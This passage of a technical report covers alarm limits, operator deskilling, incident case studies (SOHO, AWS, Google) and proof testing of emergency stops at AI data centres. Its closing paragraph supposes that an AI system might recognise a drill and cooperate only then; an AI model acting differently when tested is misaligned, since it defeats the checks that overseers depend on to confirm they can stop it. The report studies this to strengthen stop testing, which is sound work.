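"High water mark" is JPL's term for the closest a monitor has come to its limit. Suppose a monitor stops a pump after five high temperature readings in a row. If the monitor has counted to four several times this week, the pump is still running but may soon stop.

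JPL requires the stored log to identify each monitor and response that has been active and give its time, preferably with the measurement that triggered the response, so that people can reconstruct the order of events. A site has to keep its clocks synchronized for that order to be right. If a coolant pump stops at 02:00:01 and chips start to fail at 02:00:09, the pump is the likely cause. But if the pump controller's clock is ten seconds fast, the log will show the chips failing first.

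A repair can destroy evidence of the original fault. Restarting a machine clears its working memory, and reinstalling its software may erase the log. JPL says a response to a fault must not overwrite diagnostic data, unless the fault has already interfered with the recording. A data centre with spare machines can preserve the evidence easily by moving the job to a spare and leaving the faulty machine untouched until software has copied its memory and logs.

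Without such records, a successful repair can leave the cause unknown for years. *Mission Assurance Practices for Satellite Operations* (Childers, 2013) describes a mission whose operators dealt with a receiver problem by switching to the spare, without consulting the companies that had built the equipment. Nobody discovered for years that a mistaken command had caused the problem.

### Decline behind good service

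If a cluster has 50 spare machines, loses two machines a day and gets none back, its spares run out after 25 days (illustrative figures). Until then, the software moves each failed machine's work to a spare, and customers see no interruption. The next failure, on day 26, stops the job. A screen that showed only whether jobs were running would give operators no warning.

Dividing the number of spares by the daily loss gives the number of days they will last. If a system starts with 50 spares and loses two a day, and new machines take 14 days to arrive, someone has to order them when 28 spares remain, at the end of day 11. The rate matters as much as the count, because if losses then rise to four a day, the 28 spares will last only a week, half the delivery time.

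Bainbridge (1983), a psychologist who studied industrial control rooms, warned in *Ironies of Automation* that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure by compensating for it until the failure is beyond anyone's control. Bainbridge recommended that automation also watch for unusual movements in whatever it controls. For example, a cooling controller might keep a hall at 24°C by running its pumps harder each week. The temperature would look normal, so the controller should also report the pump speed.

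### How many alarms a person can handle

An owner who turns all these measurements into alarms creates the opposite problem of too many alarms. Refineries and chemical plants have numerical limits on alarms, mainly from EEMUA 191, a guide by an association of equipment users, and ISA-18.2, an American standard. The IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) compiles their figures.

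| Measure, for one operator's console | Target | Poor |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of alarms in ten minutes | About 1 | More than 2 |
| Most alarms in any ten minutes | 10 or fewer | More than 20 |
| Share of time in an alarm flood | Under 1% | Over 2.5% |
| Alarms that have stayed on for a long time, such as 24 hours | Fewer than 5 (ISA) or 10 (EEMUA) | More than 20 |

An alarm flood starts when more than ten alarms arrive in ten minutes and ends when the rate drops below five in ten minutes. About 80% of alarms should have low priority, 15% medium and 5% high. The target of one alarm every ten minutes assumes that an operator needs about that long to assess a problem, act on it and see the reading recover.

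Experiments suggest that people can handle more alarms than the long-run target for a while. In Uhack's *Empirically evaluating and developing alarm rate standards* (2010), 39 volunteers ran a simulated pipeline through ten scenarios, half with alarms listed by time and half with alarms grouped by category. Chemical Processing's *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?*, by two people involved in the research, says that the students responded as quickly at ten alarms in ten minutes as at one. At 20 they were significantly slower, though less so when the display grouped the alarms by priority. Another account of the experiment, with the same title as Uhack's, recommends at most one alarm a minute, ten times the long-run target.

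A follow-up study tested 25 working pipeline and refinery operators. According to *Performance of control room operators in alarm management* (2011), they worked through six one-hour scenarios with 15 to 30 alarms every ten minutes. Chemical Processing reports that they took an average of 19 seconds per alarm at the lowest rate and almost 26 at the highest, when a queue began to build up. At the highest rate, the alarms arriving every ten minutes would take about 13 minutes to handle.

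The participants only had to respond to alarms, whereas real operators also adjust the plant, talk to technicians and write reports. Chemical Engineering's *Understand and Cure High Alarm Rates* argues that people can manage ten alarms in ten minutes only for short periods and if the alarms are simple. The experiments are therefore a better guide to a brief emergency than to a twelve-hour shift, where the lower target still makes sense.

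Operators who get too many alarms stop believing them. HPOG's *Alarm handling*, an industry briefing note, describes an Australian gas plant where explosions killed two people in September 1998. Its operators routinely ignored alarms, which came 300 to 400 times a day, or only two or three times every ten minutes. During one incident they received 8,500 alarms, at about 12 a minute.

A console's average alarm rate can look good despite a flood like that. If a console gets 120 extra alarms in one hour each month, its monthly average rises by less than 0.03 alarms per ten minutes. After a fire killed two employees at an Ohio refinery in 2022, investigators asked the publisher of ISA-18.2 to add targets for individual floods, including their duration and peak alarm rate. The publisher has agreed, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Recommendation Status Change Summary* (2025).

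Rules that are each reasonable can together produce too many alarms. Schliemann-Haug (2024), in *Alarm Management in the Maritime Industry*, collected the experiences of 65 watchkeepers on 15 ships for Lloyd's Register, which sets technical standards for ships. The foreword attributes the problem to the "unintended consequences" of combining many separate alarm requirements in one ship. A data centre can easily develop the same problem, because the makers of its chips, network and cooling system each choose their own alarms.

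The network that Malik describes had about 3,000 incidents a day, or 21 every ten minutes. If each incident set off one alarm, the site would need 21 operators on duty to meet the target. The process-industry limits may not suit a computing site exactly, and the IChemE Safety Centre advises other industries to adjust them, but one person still could not follow 21 incidents every ten minutes.

A data centre can send people one alarm for each cause instead of one for each symptom, and list successful repairs in a summary at the end of the shift. Spares that are running low or repairs that are becoming more frequent should still raise an alarm. Remote sites need particular care because nobody is there to look at the equipment. Operations Engineer's *EEMUA releases guidance on industrial alarm systems* (2024) reports that the fourth edition of EEMUA 191 adds material on remote sites.

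Even a well-designed alarm may go unanswered. Human Factors 101's *Alarm management* quotes 1997 advice from Britain's Health and Safety Executive that a plant's ultimate safety shouldn't depend on an operator responding to a control-system alarm.

### Measurements that bypass the system

An alarm can't be more reliable than the measurement it depends on. Before the explosion at Texaco's refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, in July 1994, a control valve was shut while the control system showed it as open, according to the Health and Safety Executive's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*. Operators who checked the valve's status would have wrongly ruled out a closed valve as the explanation. A separate flow meter beyond the valve could have shown them that nothing was getting through.

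Bainbridge endorses a suggestion to wire a control room's main readings directly to the display and use software only for the details. Otherwise, operators who are used to computer screens may have nothing to look at when the computer fails. Direct readings also won't repeat a software error that has misled the repair program.

At a data centre, a coolant thermometer and the power and traffic meters that confirm a stop can provide some of these readings. Each instrument should have its own line to the control room. If the scheduler lists a hall as idle but the power meter shows two megawatts, someone should go and look. Operators should see these readings every day so that they know what is normal and can recognise an unusual reading.

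### Left with the hard cases

Accurate readings are of little use to operators who no longer know how to act on them. Bainbridge argues that automation tends to put operators in this position. A designer who regards people as unreliable automates as much as possible and leaves operators the tasks that nobody could work out how to automate. Operators have to monitor the automation and take over when it fails.

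Taking over requires skills that fade without practice. An experienced operator changes a process smoothly with a few actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and has to keep correcting. After months of only watching, an experienced operator may perform like an inexperienced one. People usually have to take over when something is already wrong, so they need more skill than they would during normal operation.

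Diagnosis also suffers when people rarely run the plant themselves, because they recall best what they use often and learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing the results. They also need to know what the plant is doing now. Bainbridge notes that operators of manual plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for this. An engineer called into an emergency doesn't have that time.

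Monitoring an automated system is also hard. Bainbridge cites studies of vigilance in which even highly motivated people couldn't effectively watch a display where little happened for more than about half an hour. Making people write down the readings doesn't help much, because they can copy numbers without noticing what they are. And if the owner installed a computer because it makes better and faster decisions than people, the person monitoring it can't check each decision as it happens and can judge only whether the results seem acceptable.

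Early automation could look safer than it was because its operators had once run the same plants by hand. Bainbridge reports a worry that the next generation of operators would never acquire the skills to do so. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* reviews the argument three decades later and finds that technology has become faster and more reliable but the ironies remain.

AI data centres may be entering the same period. Malik advises owners to start by automating frequent, simple incidents, where mistakes do little damage, but new engineers learn on those incidents. Suppose ten engineers each handle 12 incidents of one type a month, or 120 in total. If agents resolve 96.6% of them, the rate Malik reports for qualified incidents, about four a month are left for the whole team. Each engineer will then see one about every two and a half months, and it will probably be unusual.

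Malik mentions the fear that engineers will lose their skills, but lists it as a form of cultural resistance and doesn't measure whether it is happening. *AI and the ironies of automation* applies Bainbridge's argument to office workers who monitor AI agents, but it is a commentary, not an experiment. Each owner therefore has to measure how quickly engineers lose the ability to take over from agents.

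### Can training or better displays make up for it?

Bainbridge thought practice could help. Operators could control the plant by hand for a short time in every shift or, failing that, use a simulator. A crude simulator is enough to teach how a process behaves, but operators need a realistic one to practice fast reactions. Simulators can't reproduce faults that nobody has anticipated, so training should also teach general ways of investigating a problem. Bainbridge's last irony is that operators of the most reliable systems may need the most training, because they get the least practice at work.

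The alarm experiments support the case for experience. When the professionals repeated part of the student experiment, the two groups performed about equally at 10 alarms in ten minutes, but at 20 the professionals were about twice as fast. So an owner can't judge operators' skill from their performance on quiet shifts. However, the professionals worked in control rooms, so the result doesn't show how well they would have done after a year of watching software do the job.

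The evidence for better displays is weaker. Grouping alarms by priority helped the students a lot and the professionals less, though 80% of the professionals preferred it. The professionals also saw fewer high-priority alarms, which may explain some of the difference.

Bainbridge describes a 1980 study in which operators with a computer aid performed worse than those without one. They still made the decisions themselves, and checking the computer's answer was extra work. An AI assistant that explains faults to the engineer on duty could have the same effect.

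Malik proposes retraining engineers to teach and govern AI systems. That prepares them for their new job as auditors, but spending the year writing policies gives them no practice at finding a broken router under pressure. In *The ironies of 'human factors'*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) extend Bainbridge's criticism to the usual remedies, arguing that relying on training, procedures and design can also increase the problems it is meant to reduce.

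Handling real incidents is probably the best way for engineers to practice, and the owner can reserve some for them. In the example above, the software could pass a random tenth of the routine incidents to engineers, if the faults can safely wait. That would be 12 a month, so each engineer would get at least one. The repairs would take longer, but the owner would learn how well the team could cope without the agents.

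### How controllers nearly lost SOHO

On 25 June 1998, controllers lost contact with SOHO, a spacecraft that ESA and NASA use to study the Sun. The investigation board found no fault on board (NASA/ESA, 1998). Mistakes on the ground had disabled part of the spacecraft's safe mode, and controllers then hurried the recovery.

SOHO had three gyroscopes to measure its roll, the rotation about the axis pointing at the Sun. Safe mode relied on Gyro A to control the roll. Gyro B separately detected excessive roll, and the main control computer normally used Gyro C. Because gyros wear out, the team stopped them when it didn't need them.

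In February 1997 a member of the team modified a command sequence so that it could stop Gyro A. The new version left out the instruction that would restart the gyro if SOHO entered safe mode. Nobody outside the team knew about the change. The team first used the new option on 24 June 1998, during a schedule that combined several jobs it had previously done separately. The times below are US Eastern.

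| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7:16 p.m. | An error in another command sequence has left Gyro B reading 20 times too high. This triggers safe mode, which now depends on the stopped Gyro A. |
| 9:25 p.m. | Controllers start the recovery. They correct Gyro B but don't notice that Gyro A has stopped. |
| 10:34 p.m. | The control computer, now using Gyro A, calculates a roll error that doesn't exist. It fires the thrusters and sets SOHO spinning. |
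| 10:35 p.m. | Gyro B correctly detects the spin and triggers safe mode again. |
| 11:21 p.m. | Controllers start a second recovery. |
| 11:53 p.m. | Gyro A shows no roll and Gyro B does. Controllers decide that Gyro B is faulty and turn it off. |
| 12:35 a.m. | The thrusters spin SOHO up again, and the check that would have caught it is off. |
| 12:38 a.m. | SOHO has tilted more than five degrees from the Sun, which triggers safe mode a third time. Without a working roll gyro, safe mode can't steady the spacecraft. |
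| 12:43 a.m. | Contact ends. |

The controllers could have prevented the loss at any time in those five hours by checking whether Gyro A was spinning. They did not check, although their written instructions required it. They also did not carry out another required step, examining the last three sets of data that SOHO had stored before entering safe mode, which would have shown that the gyro had stopped.

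SOHO could have stayed in safe mode for at least 48 hours, but the team began the first recovery after about two hours and the second after 46 minutes. A similar shortcut in March had sent SOHO back into safe mode without lasting damage, and the board thought this had made the team overconfident.

The control room couldn't display the stored data in a convenient form. Somebody had reported this in 1994, but nobody had fixed it. A new control room could display the data, but the team moved back to the old one after the first safe mode.

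The team was also too small for the work. It relied on two outside experts who knew the spacecraft well, but neither knew the computer language of the command sequences. One was busy with a scientist's request and a discrepancy between two simulators when SOHO entered safe mode for the second time. Nobody called the formal review that should have taken place before anyone declared a key component faulty. NASA's operations director spent less than a tenth of the working week on SOHO, and a new director had taken over three weeks earlier.

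The board also found that three of the four regulators connecting the batteries had been off for months without anyone noticing. The spacecraft had kept working, so nobody had a reason to look. The board had no evidence that the regulators being off contributed to the loss of control.

SOHO's operators followed the rule that people, not software, should end safe mode. The rule failed because they were in a hurry and relied on a gyro that wasn't spinning. Nobody compared its readings with other data that contradicted them, including the thruster firings and the Sun sensor readings. An owner who requires human approval for a restart should therefore also require a minimum wait.

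Engineers eventually saved the mission. ESA's *SOHO pointing at the Sun again* (1998) reports that SOHO turned fully towards the Sun on 16 September. By December all its instruments were working, but it no longer had a spare roll gyro, according to ESA's *SOHO Recertification Board recommendations* (1998).

### A fault that AWS's automation couldn't clear

SOHO's controllers turned off a protection that was working. In October 2025, engineers at AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, instead had to deal with automation that had caused a fault and then couldn't repair it. The fault disrupted DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services depend on (AWS, *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, 2025).

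One program regularly made a new plan for the database's DNS records. Three copies of another program, each in a separate zone, applied the plans. Late on 19 October, two of those copies, here called A and B, interfered with each other.

1. Copy A checked that its plan was newer than the one in use, but unusual delays then held it up.
2. Copy B put a much newer plan into effect and began deleting old ones.
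3. Copy A finally applied its plan over the newer one. Its check was out of date by then.
4. Copy B deleted copy A's plan because it was old, although it was now the one in use.

All the addresses for the database's regional entry point disappeared at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time. The deletion also left the records in a state that stopped all three copies from applying another plan.

Engineers found the DNS problem within 50 minutes and had restored all the records by 2:25 a.m. While restoring them, they also had to repair some of their own internal tools. Customers couldn't open support cases because a faulty account system blocked legitimate users after the support site switched to another region as planned.

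When the database came back, another failure began. AWS tracks each physical server it rents out with a lease, a record that expires unless a program renews it. Many leases had expired during the outage. The program that managed them tried to set up so many at once that its attempts timed out and went back in the queue, and it could no longer make progress.

AWS had "no established operational recovery procedure" for this situation. Engineers tried several remedies and took 109 minutes to reach one that worked. They limited new requests and began restarting selected machines at 4:14 a.m., and all the leases were back 74 minutes later, by 5:28 a.m.

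Other automation later took healthy capacity out of use because new servers had joined the service before their network settings arrived and so failed their health checks. Engineers restored that capacity at 9:36 a.m. by turning off the automatic switching between zones. AWS puts the end of the event at 2:20 p.m., more than 14 hours after it began.

AWS then turned off the DNS automation worldwide until it could fix the flaw. It also planned to limit how much capacity failed health checks could remove, and to test how the lease program recovers. AWS has promised to publish a summary after every major event and keep it available for at least five years. Other owners can use these summaries to check whether their systems have the same weaknesses.

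The engineers succeeded partly because they could turn the automation off without shutting down the services it managed. Every repair program needs an off switch like that. The owner also needs another way to do the program's work while it is off, and people who have recently done the work that way.

### What to ask of an operator

Anyone judging whether a site's staff could take over should start with who is on duty at the worst time, such as 3 a.m. on a public holiday. Brabazon and Conlin (2001), in *Assessing the safety of staffing arrangements for process operations*, developed a method for judging staffing after British regulators saw chemical companies cutting their operating teams. A data centre that replaces engineers with agents should undergo the same assessment. The assessment should name a person in charge and at least two people who understand each major system, because one may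 be asleep or busy with another fault.

Childers recommends separating the immediate response from the investigation. The crew on duty follows fixed instructions until the satellite is safe. A response team of specialists then looks for the cause, and a review board approves any unusual configuration change. At a small site, the same people may have to do more than one of these jobs, but the person who proposes turning off a protection shouldn't also approve it.

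The operator should show when people last ran part of the site without the repair software, and how well they did. Childers calls for certification, regular proficiency training and practice under stress. A useful drill measures how long people take to diagnose the fault correctly, since anyone can acknowledge an alarm quickly. It should include a burst of alarms, because experts and beginners perform alike in a quiet drill. The simulator must also match the current system. The simulator for the SOHO spacecraft lacked some of the changes that engineers had made to the onboard software.

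Written recovery steps should be short enough to use at night. Based on what went wrong with SOHO, they might read:

1. Keep the site in safe mode for the agreed minimum time, unless waiting would itself do harm.
2. Read the records from before the fault, and list which protections are on.
3. Explain any readings that disagree with one another.
4. Get a second qualified person's approval before turning off a protection or declaring a component faulty.
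5. Make one change at a time, and check its effect before making the next.

SOHO's team skipped its written steps, so a box to tick isn't enough. The form could include a field for something people can find only by looking, such as each pump's speed and whether it matches the flow.

Written steps can't cover every fault. Bainbridge calls it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to provide intelligence. An assessor should therefore talk to the engineers on the night shift as well as their managers. The assessor could pick a repair the software made last week and ask an engineer why it was needed, what else could have caused the same symptoms, and what to do if the same repair fails next time.

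## Testing that the stop will work

An emergency stop can break years before anybody needs it. When a cooling pump fails, the hall gets hot and someone investigates, but if the contacts of an emergency breaker weld together, the servers keep running and nobody notices the fault until someone presses the button. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, a set of lecture slides on safety systems, explain that such a failure stays hidden until the next emergency or test, whichever comes first. Engineers call a periodic test for hidden failures a proof test.

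### How often to test

The usual calculation assumes that hidden failures happen at random and at a steady rate, that a test finds every one, and that people repair them at once. If a stop has λ hidden failures a year, the chance that it has broken by t years after a test is 1 − e^(−λt), which is close to λt when λt is small. The chance therefore climbs in nearly a straight line, from zero just after one test to λT just before the next, where T is the time between tests. An emergency can come at any point on that line, so the average is half the final value:

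average probability of failure on demand ≈ rate of hidden failures × time between tests ÷ 2

"On demand" means when somebody needs the stop. Green and Bell (2017), in *Proof Testing… A key performance indicator for designers and end users*, derive this formula for industrial plants. They also give the safety integrity levels (SILs), the probability bands that two international standards, IEC 61508 and IEC 61511, use to grade safety functions. SIL 1 covers 0.01 up to 0.1, SIL 2 covers 0.001 up to 0.01, and SIL 3 covers 0.0001 up to 0.001.

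The table works the formula for an illustrative stop with 0.02 hidden failures a year, or one every 50 years.

| Time between tests | Average chance of failure on demand | Average time out of order | Band |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 0.0008 | 7 hours a year | SIL 3 |
| One year | 0.01 | 3.7 days a year | Border of SIL 1 and SIL 2 |
| Ten years | 0.09 | 34 days a year | SIL 1 |

For ten years, the formula gives 0.10, slightly above the exact figure of 0.094, because it assumes that the chance of failure rises in a straight line, when the rise actually slows over time. By the end of the ten years, the chance that the stop is broken is 18%. The probability of failure sets only the highest level that can be claimed for a safety function, so a badly designed stop doesn't earn SIL 3 even if its figure is good.

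HSE's *Partial Proof Testing Example*, guidance from the British safety regulator, limits the formula to functions that are needed at most once a year and at most twice as often as they are tested.

An owner can choose a target probability of failure and calculate how often to test the stop to meet it. Risknowlogy's *How to decide the proof test frequency?* quotes the 2016 edition of IEC 61511, which requires plants to set the frequency of tests by this kind of calculation. To reduce the illustrative stop's probability of failing on demand to 0.001, the owner would have to test it about every five weeks.

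A clean test record at one site is weak evidence that a stop fails as rarely as assumed. A stop assumed to develop 0.02 hidden failures a year, but which actually develops 0.1, would still have a 37% chance of passing ten yearly tests in a row. An owner with 25 similar sites should pool the results, because 25 stops with 0.02 failures a year each should produce a failed test about every two years. If failures come much more often than that, the assumed rate was too low.

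Testing more often isn't always better, because the stop may not work during a test. A monthly test that disables the stop for two hours makes it unavailable for 24 hours a year, more than three times as long as hidden failures would. To avoid running risky jobs without a working stop, the owner can keep a second stop ready during the test or pause those jobs.

### Tests that miss some of the failures

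Many tests exercise only part of the stop. An operator might send a stop order, see the receiver acknowledge it and record a pass without anyone checking that the breaker can open. Green and Bell give similar examples from industrial plants, such as failing to check that a valve closes fully. In *Pfd formulae considering imperfect proof tests*, Gabriel, Menck and Hildebrandt (2016) call the assumption that tests reveal every hidden failure "overly optimistic" for many uses, because provoking a real upset may be impractical or dangerous.

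Suppose that monthly tests find 90% of the illustrative stop's hidden failures, and that only a full test every ten years finds the rest. The failures that the monthly tests can find contribute 0.00075 to the chance that the stop won't work when needed. The other 10% contribute 0.1 × 0.02 × 10 ÷ 2, or 0.01. The total is slightly worse than a complete test once a year would give, even though the stop is tested twelve times as often. An owner in this position should run the full test more often before adding more partial tests.

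### Why a second stop helps less than it should

If two stops are tested yearly, each fails once in 100 uses, and their failures are independent, they should fail together about 1.3 times in 10,000. This is higher than the 1 in 10,000 found by multiplying the two rates, because both stops become more likely to be broken as the next test approaches.

Now suppose that a tenth of hidden failures hit both stops at once. The same technician may have wired both wrongly, or both breakers may have come from one bad batch. The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508-6* (2024) shows how the standard adds a separate term for such shared causes. In simplified form:

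chance that both fail ≈ (0.9 × 0.02)² ÷ 3 + (0.1 × 0.02) ÷ 2 ≈ 0.0011

The shared failures account for about nine-tenths of the result and move the pair from SIL 3 to SIL 2. A third stop of the same kind would improve the figure only to 0.0010. The owner would gain more by buying a different kind of stop, or by testing the two existing ones six months apart. With staggered tests, a shared fault that a test of either stop can reveal lasts at most six months instead of a year.

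When one of a stop's two redundant channels needs repair, engineers should switch off only that channel. In an example by Lundteigen and Rausand, the chance that both channels are broken without anyone knowing is only 0.00003. Switching off both for a month whenever either needs repair adds 0.0015 to the chance that the stop won't work, which is more than 50 times as much.

A power failure at one of Google's London data centres on 20 October 2026 illustrates a shared cause. The site had two utility feeds, A and B, and two controllers that could start its generators. According to Google Cloud (2026), a quarterly generator test on 14 October had revealed problems, and staff had opened the breaker on feed B for repairs. At 6:53 a.m. an underground cable fault cut feed A.

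The sensors for feed B were on the utility's side of the open breaker, where the line was still live. Both controllers ran the same logic and read the same sensors, so both registered a healthy supply and neither started the generators. Staff then tried to use the controllers to transfer to another supply, but the controllers blocked the order because of the same reading. The batteries ran out and the servers lost power at 7:00. Staff restored the supply at 7:54 by connecting a standby utility line, but most customers' services didn't recover until 1:08 p.m.

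A part that connects two power supplies can also disable both. Techzine's *Emergency systems cause Google Cloud outage* reports that in an earlier outage at a Google site in Ohio, the battery systems failed and probably also kept the generators' electricity from reaching the equipment. Technicians had to bypass the batteries. Both cases involve equipment meant to keep a site on, but the equipment that turns it off can have the same weaknesses.

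### Keeping the stop separate from ordinary control

Lundteigen and Rausand use the failure-on-demand figure for safety functions that operate independently of the ordinary control system. Their example is a storage tank whose control system regulates how fast it fills. If the control system's valve opens by mistake, the tank may overflow. A separate level sensor, logic unit and shutdown valve prevent that. If the shutdown relied on the control system's own valve, one stuck valve would both cause the emergency and prevent the shutdown. The chance that the stop fails in an ordinary month would then be irrelevant, because the stop would already have failed whenever people needed it.

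JPL applies a related rule to spacecraft, whose fault protection should not depend on the science instruments or their data. The scheduler's cancel button at an AI site is part of ordinary control, so the safety stop needs its own meter, logic and breaker. The owner should also ask what happens to the stop if its power supply or signal wire fails. A breaker that needs a steady current to stay closed will open if the current is lost, but one that needs a pulse to open may be unable to open.

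### Trying a backup without losing the spacecraft

A test can be dangerous, because the untested equipment may not work. NASA JPL describes how engineers faced this problem on Voyager 1 some 25 years after launch. The electronics that converted readings from the probe's position sensors had shown signs of trouble for two years. Switching to the spare electronics also meant switching to a spare Sun sensor and star tracker, which nobody had tested since 1980. If the spares gave the computer wrong readings of where the probe was pointing, its antenna could turn away from Earth.

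The team programmed a temporary change that would reverse itself after just enough time to evaluate the backup. A command from Earth took nearly 12 hours to arrive, so engineers could not have reversed the change quickly. During the trial, the backup system unexpectedly locked onto the Sun. Nine days later the team made the final change, this time using gyroscopes to hold the probe steady. Because the original equipment still worked, it became the new backup.

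A data centre can test a spare command link the same way, using the timed reversal that some network equipment offers. The stop itself shouldn't have such a timer, so people should release the latch by hand after each test.

Testing is easier if an unnecessary stop does no harm. JPL's rule that a false alarm must not endanger the spacecraft also means that engineers can safely trigger the response as a test. An owner who is afraid to test the stop even at a quiet time should find out what it would break and fix that first.

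Tests also work best alongside a systematic search of the design for faults. Many of JPL's backups failed to take over, and JPL attributes this to faults that such a search could have found. Engineers need a complete diagram of the circuits where a unit and its backup connect, and a complete list of the ways each part can fail, including electrical interference that can affect both units at once. At an AI site, the same search would cover the login servers, network switches and power lines that two stops share.

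### What STEREO's engineers learned

A successful test is little evidence of how the system will behave after somebody changes the software. *STEREO Fault Protection Challenges and Lessons Learned* (Cancro and Trela, 2009) describes tests of the fault protection on two nearly identical NASA probes that study the Sun. The team planned 31 tests. Ten were "core" tests, which covered the basic functions that keep a probe safe, and engineers repeated these on both probes as the software changed. They didn't have to repeat the other 21 once those had passed.

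In one of those 21, a simulated fault in the onboard clock left the spacecraft unresponsive. Engineers fixed the software bug and reran the test successfully, but later software releases exposed the original flaw again. The repeat tests didn't include the clock test, so engineers discovered the flaw only when another team used the full set of tests to check a simulator.

The team had left the clock test out of the core set because operators had a workaround. Cancro and Trela acknowledge there was a case for adding it after the failure. At an AI site, any test that has ever ended with people unable to command the system should be repeated after every software update.

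Someone also has to read the test results. The team's 113 test runs, each four to eight hours long, produced more than four billion measurements. Engineers worked through the backlog much faster after they wrote a program that let them examine up to 2,500 measurements side by side.

Having two probes also helped after launch. When one unfolded its main antenna, a switch indicated that the antenna hadn't fully opened. Engineers compared how the two probes had turned in response and concluded that the switch was faulty. An owner with two similar halls can likewise compare their power readings during a stop instead of relying on a single indicator.

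### How long Google's off switch took

On 12 June 2025, Google Cloud engineers needed an off switch they had built in advance. The fault was in Service Control, a program that checks whether each request to Google's services has permission and is within its quota. Two weeks earlier, Google had added a feature to the program, along with a "red button" to turn the feature off. A change to the quota data then introduced blank fields that crashed the program worldwide. *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (Ventrata, 2025) reproduces the Google incident report that gives these times.

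| Time since the start | What happened |
|---|---|
| Seconds | The bad data reached every region |
| 2 minutes | Engineers were investigating |
| 10 minutes | They had found the cause and were preparing the switch |
| 25 minutes | The switch was ready to send out |
| 40 minutes | The switch had reached every region, and smaller ones were recovering |
| About 1 hour | Google published its first notice, late because the status page had failed too |
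| Up to 2 hours 40 minutes | The largest affected region recovered |

Congdon (2025), in *When Red Buttons Aren't Enough*, considers the 40-minute response quite fast. The diagnosis was fast, at 10 minutes, but engineers spent half of the remaining 30 preparing a switch that already existed. A shorter report by Google (2025) shows that most regions took about two hours to recover fully. In the largest region, so many copies of the program restarted at once that they overloaded the database they all needed.

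Google had released the feature region by region, which is normally a good precaution, but the faulty code never ran during the release because only a certain kind of change to the quota data would trigger it. Similarly, installing a stop at 20 sites doesn't test whether it works at any of them.

One of Google's planned remedies was to make Service Control "fail open", so that requests go through if a check breaks. This keeps customers online, but a latch that failed open would let stopped jobs restart. OpenAI's 35-second halt instead blocks model output if the halt system fails. An owner who makes other checks fail open after an outage has to exclude the latch.

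### A building that had to go dark

No AI company appears to have published the results of a full shutdown drill in 2026. An emergency in Paris in April 2023 is a useful substitute. A water leak started a fire in a battery room, and firefighters ordered Google to cut the power to an entire data centre building. According to Google Cloud (2023), engineers learned of the order at 10:51 p.m. Pacific time, began moving work elsewhere, and had the building completely off 38 minutes later, at 11:29. Firefighters had warned them almost three hours earlier that a shutdown was coming.

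The shutdown revealed that an important database had its copies in the wrong places. Google's Paris region had three buildings, and each should have held one copy, but two copies were in the building that lost power. This stopped the database and took down many services across the region. The database came back nearly 14 hours after the shutdown began, partly because the fire took so long to put out.

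Google then kept its access-control system offline for almost two more hours. The system had missed 13 hours of updates, so it might have accepted someone whose permission a customer had since withdrawn. The same could happen at an AI site if people revoke a model's credentials during a stop and the site loads an old copy of the access list when power returns. A restart test should therefore check that everything people turned off is still off.

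Restoring service often takes much longer than stopping it. In July 2026, Google shut down equipment in the Netherlands after a power fault disabled the cooling. The outage lasted 14 hours and 55 minutes, according to w.media's *Electrical fault knocked out Google Cloud’s Netherlands zone* (2026).

### A test plan for an AI site

A drill at an AI site should measure four things.

| What to find out | How to test it | What counts as a failure |
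|---|---|---|
| Time from order to effect | The person on duty gives the order through the real command channel, and separate traffic and power meters time the result | The stop takes longer than the time to harm |
| Whether jobs restart | Stop a harmless job, restart the scheduler and the machines, and wait longer than the slowest automatic retry | Any copy of the job starts, at this site or another |
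| Whether backup power drops | Open one hall's emergency breakers while the grid, batteries and generators are all available | The hall's servers still draw power |
| Whether people can restore service | The night shift restarts the hall from written instructions | Revoked access returns, records are missing, or customers' backups run out first |

A test should time the stop from the moment someone decides to stop the system, because finding the right phone number is part of the delay. The test should also last long enough for every repair program to run. If one runs only once a day, a stop that has held for ten minutes hasn't yet been tested against it.

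Tests should increase in scale. An owner might stop one isolated machine every month, one hall every quarter and the whole site once a year, after warning customers. For the 10,000-GPU cluster in the earlier examples, suppose each hall has 1,000 GPUs, which are idle for four hours during a hall test, and the yearly test stops the whole site for eight hours. At $2 per GPU-hour, the hall and site tests cost $192,000 a year, about 0.1% of what the cluster earns. The owner should also repeat the relevant tests after any change to the scheduler, the power system or the stop itself.

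Some tests should take place while part of the site is out of service, because the London fault appeared only with one breaker open. After that fault, Google ran tests that cut the active utility feed and moved the full load to the generators. It also rewrote its emergency instructions, had staff practise them twice a shift and began checking controllers at similar sites.

Green and Bell recommend that a senior, competent person try out each written procedure before others rely on it. The procedure should give the expected response time and state what counts as a pass. The record should name the testers and describe the equipment as they found it and as they left it. If a breaker opens only on the second attempt, the tester should record a failure, because in an emergency it must open on the first. The record of how the testers left the equipment matters because they may have disconnected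 a wire for the test and forgotten to reconnect it.

The owner should decide in advance what happens if the stop fails a test. Until people repair it, the site should either rely on a second stop that has just passed its own test or suspend the jobs that make a stop necessary.

### What testing can't establish

The failure-on-demand formula assumes random failures, such as a part that wears out or sticks, but a design error causes a failure whenever the same conditions recur. The London controllers would have failed to start the generators every time the same breaker was open and the same line was live. Monthly tests with both breakers closed would have produced an excellent record without revealing the error.

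An owner also cannot make up for this by counting successful drills. Showing with 95% confidence that a stop fails less than once in 1,000 uses would take about 3,000 successful trials in a row, or 250 years of monthly drills. Even then, the result would hold only for conditions like those in the drills.

Other evidence can fill some of the gap. Engineers who didn't design the stop can review it, thoroughly if its program is short enough to read in full. They can also deliberately introduce faults and test unusual configurations, especially those that occur during repairs. Two stops that work on different principles and come from different teams are less likely to share a mistake. Every real stop also provides evidence, so the owner should investigate near misses and slow responses as carefully as failures.

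An AI system is harder to test than a valve because it might recognise a drill and cooperate only then. In that case, 3,000 successful drills would not show how it would behave in a real emergency. Unannounced drills during normal work help, but the owner can't be sure that they look real to the system.

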